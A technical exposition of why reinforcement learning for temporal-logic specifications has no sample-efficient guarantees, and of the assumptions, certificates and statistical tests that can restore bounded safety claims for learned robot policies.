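To extend the result to other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for an infinite sequence of labels in which no finite prefix settles whether the formula holds. Under □¬u, for example, an infinite sequence without u satisfies the formula, but a single u at any point would violate it. They attach the safe labels to g and h and the violating ones to q, so that satisfying the formula in this environment is equivalent to reaching h. Every formula that isn't finitary has either a satisfying sequence of this kind or a failing sequence that, at every point, could still have continued in a way that satisfied the formula.

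The proof uses only finite environments, so continuous states don't cause the difficulty. Access to a simulator doesn't remove the difficulty either, because the theorem covers algorithms that can sample any action from any state they choose.

Yang and colleagues also ran 15 combinations of reward and learning algorithm, none of them LCRL, on the counterexample and on a grid. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy kept rising. Yang and colleagues call this growth exponential, but they reduced p by a constant factor at each step, so exponential growth across the steps is compatible with the 1/p in the bound.

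The theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee, without prior knowledge of the environment, that a given amount of training will be enough. Because this is a worst-case result, an algorithm may still find the best policy eventually, as Q-learning does when its convergence conditions hold, and may learn quickly in environments without rare events.

### Small errors in the model

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result at the same time, that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications. Yang and colleagues point out that this is the weaker theorem, because it shows only that some safety specification is unlearnable, not that every non-finitary formula is. Alur, Bansal and colleagues also use a different measure, the number of times during an endless training run that the algorithm's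 current policy is more than ε worse than the best policy.

The proof amounts to a robot's choice between two ledges. The robot starts on the first and can stay there or move to the second, from which it can't return. One ledge is solid, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing at each step. The robot should stay forever if the first ledge is the solid one, and move otherwise. A policy that is nearly optimal in one case is almost certain to fail in the other, but 1,000 steps of training have at most a 0.1% chance of revealing which ledge is solid.

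The same example shows that satisfaction probability is not robust to small model errors. If an estimated model is wrong by one part in a million in a single transition probability, the policy that is best in that model may have a satisfaction probability of zero in the real environment. Discounted returns change little under the same error. With γ = 0.99, a one-in-a-million risk per step adds up to a discounted risk of about 0.0001, so a policy chosen from the slightly wrong model is still nearly optimal.

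Ordinary discounting therefore makes learning possible by giving slow events little weight. In Yang and colleagues' counterexample, if p is 0.00001 and γ is 0.99, even the right action is worth only about 0.001 of the final reward, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the return. Yang and colleagues class LCRL among methods that replace the formula with a relaxed version. They conjecture that these relaxed objectives can be learned from a bounded sample when the discount is fixed. But LCRL's published discount is 1 at unrewarded steps, so waiting in g does not reduce the value of the right action, however small p is. The counterexample therefore applies to LCRL's own return, and the conjecture can hold only for methods that discount every step.

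Alur and colleagues also left open whether LTL can be translated into average rewards without changing which policies are best. The 2024 translation does this. Its learning algorithm reaches the best policy only in the limit, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility results.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

One option is to limit the task to a known number of steps. "No fall in the first 1,000 steps" is finitary, so a PAC algorithm exists for it. But the sample bound that Yang and colleagues derive is large, with one term proportional to H³/ε² and another to H⁴/ε, where H is the number of steps. For a grid of 25 squares with four actions, H = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound is more than 10¹⁷ steps, even without constants or the automaton's states. A learner would usually need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

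Knowing a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities also helps. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that requires the smallest such probability as an input. If an engineer knows that every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 1%, then 300 tries without a feared outcome are good evidence that it is impossible, since a 1% outcome would fail to appear in 300 tries only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Without that knowledge, the tries are evidence only that the outcome is rare. This assumption has no direct counterpart in continuous environments, where each exact next state usually has probability zero. A shield uses a stronger kind of prior knowledge, because its abstraction specifies which outcomes are impossible.

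A more modest approach is to have the algorithm report how good its guarantee is. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Ashok and colleagues that runs for a fixed time and returns a policy together with an ε. In a hard environment, ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing about the policy.

### Discretisation with an error bound

For continuous states, a designer can divide the space into cells, learn a policy on the cells, and bound the error from the division. Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020) do this in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, for a fragment of LTL and a bounded number of steps.

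The argument needs the dynamics to be smooth in a particular sense. For some constant h, and for every set B of next states,

| P(B | s, a) − P(B | s̃, a) | ≤ h × (distance between s and s̃)

In words, two nearby states must have nearly the same chances of leading anywhere. Now let every cell behave like one representative point inside it, no further than d from any other point of the cell, and let the cell boundaries follow the label boundaries. Each step then changes the probability of success by at most hd, and over T steps the satisfaction probability in the cell model differs from the real one by at most

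T × h × d

Suppose a normally distributed random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre affects the cart's position at every step. In this case, h is about 40 per metre. To keep the error below 0.01 over 1,000 steps, d has to be 0.25 micrometres. If the representative point is in the middle of each interval, the intervals can be 0.5 micrometres long, so an 8-metre track needs about 16 million intervals. The cart's speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation would also need to be divided into intervals.

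The bound also depends on the disturbance. Without it, two different starting positions, however close, lead the cart with certainty to two different next positions. If B contains just one of those next positions, its probability is 1 from one start and 0 from the other, so no finite h exists. The 2018 rover has the same problem. Only the distance it travels is random, so if it drives east from a start slightly further north, it can never land on the line it would have followed from the original start. In this form, the bound therefore doesn't apply to the continuous tasks that LCRL was tested on, unless the designer adds noise in every direction.

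This method doesn't require the transition kernel, but it requires a reliable upper limit on h, which no finite set of samples can supply. To sample the cell model exactly, the learner must also start each step from a representative point, which is easy in a simulator but impossible on a moving cart. Because the error grows with T, the bound gives no guarantee for an infinite run.

### Supermartingale certificates

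A certificate for an infinite run is possible if someone knows the dynamics well. It applies to one fixed policy, and it doesn't matter how that policy was trained or whether it is optimal. The designer looks for a function V that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state;
- V(s) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state;
- E( V(s′) | s ) ≤ V(s) in every safe state, where s′ is the next state under the policy.

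A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is called a supermartingale. V acts as a danger level that doesn't rise on average, and a result known as Ville's inequality then gives

Pr( the run ever enters an unsafe state | s₀ ) ≤ V(s₀)

If each run stops when it first enters an unsafe state, the average of V over all runs is still at most V(s₀) at any time. V is at least 1 on every stopped run, so the fraction of runs that have stopped can't exceed V(s₀).

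Consider a rover x metres from the edge of a crater, where x can be any real number. Its policy is to drive away from the edge. At each step it gains 1 metre with probability 0.8 and slides back 1 metre with probability 0.2. Let V(x) = 4^(−x), which is at least 1 once the rover is over the edge. The expected next value is

0.8 × 4^(−x−1) + 0.2 × 4^(−x+1) = (0.2 + 0.8) × 4^(−x) = V(x)

so the third condition holds everywhere. A rover that starts 5 metres from the edge has a chance of at most 4⁻⁵, or about 0.1%, of ever falling in, with no limit on the length of the run.

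The certificate depends on the accuracy of the 0.2 figure for the probability that the rover slides back. If the rover slides back 30% of the time, the expected next value is 1.375 times V(x), the condition fails, and the true risk is 1.4% instead of 0.1%. If it slides back half the time, it is certain to fall in eventually.

A similar function can certify that the agent keeps making progress. If V ≥ 0 and its expected value falls by at least c at every step outside a target, the expected time to reach the target is at most V(s₀)/c. Suppose the same rover has to reach a station 30 metres away, and V is its distance from the station. V falls by 0.6 metres per step on average, so the expected time is at most 50 steps.

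The cart's automaton determines which functions are needed. In q₁ the function has to fall on average until the cart reaches green, and in q₂ until it reaches yellow. If these conditions hold throughout some safe region, and a separate danger function shows that the cart leaves this region with probability at most b, then the cart satisfies its whole formula with probability at least 1 − b. This argument involves no discount factor and doesn't require training to have converged.

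Finding V is the hard part. A person can guess it for a rover on a line. For a cart controlled by a neural-network policy, a program can train a second network to represent V, but must then check that the conditions hold at every state in the region, not only at the sampled ones. It can do this by checking that they hold on a fine grid, with enough margin to cover the points in between. This requires a bound on how fast V and the dynamics can change between points.

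The expectation in the third condition also requires the transition kernel, which an LCRL agent doesn't have. Salamati and colleagues (2021) address this in *Data-Driven Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Systems through Barrier Certificates*, where "barrier certificate" is another name for a function of this kind. Estimates from data bring back the problem of rare events. If sampling can only establish that the expected value of V rises by at most e per step, the bound becomes

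Pr( the run enters an unsafe state within T steps ) ≤ V(s₀) + eT

If e is one in a million, 10,000 steps add one percentage point to the risk. The bound is useless over an infinite run, as expected from the impossibility theorems.

### Testing the finished policy

Testing a policy requires a way to run it, but no knowledge of the dynamics. If a fixed policy with true failure rate f is run n times, the chance that it never fails is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when f is about 3/n, so n runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim that the policy fails in fewer than 0.1% of runs, an engineer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs if one of them fails.

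Most of the published tests are much smaller.

| Policy | Test result | What it supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm in a storage cabinet (ACQL) | 16 successes in 16 simulated runs | Fails in less than 17% of runs |
| Cart shuttling between regions (modular DDPG) | 200 successes in 200 runs | Fails in less than 1.5% of runs |
| Rover on Melas Chasma (modular DDPG) | 98.8% success from 18,202 landing sites | Fails from about 1.0% to 1.4% of sites |

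The rover's result is the most informative of the three, and it shows that the policy misses a 0.1% target by a factor of about ten. (The calculation treats the landing sites as a random sample.)

The impossibility theorems don't apply to testing, because test results cover only runs as long as the tests and don't compare the policy with the best possible one. Suppose 3,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, all without failure, bound the failure rate at 0.1% per run. A mission of 100,000 steps is a hundred times longer, so if the risk stays constant, the same results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. To test a task like the cart's, an engineer has to replace "keep visiting both regions forever" with a requirement that can be checked in a finite run, such as ten round trips within 10,000 steps.

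The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test results to choose the policy. Suppose a laboratory trains 20 policies that each fail in 1% of runs, and tests each one 300 times. Each policy has about a 5% chance of having no failures in its tests, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one has none and appears better than it is. The laboratory should test its chosen policy again on new runs.

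Finally, the test runs have to be done in the conditions in which the robot will work. Three thousand runs are easy to do in a simulator, but they measure only the failure rate there. A physical rover may slip more than the simulated one, and its sensors may mislabel ground that the simulator labels correctly. Testing on the real machine removes this doubt, but each failure may mean losing a rover.
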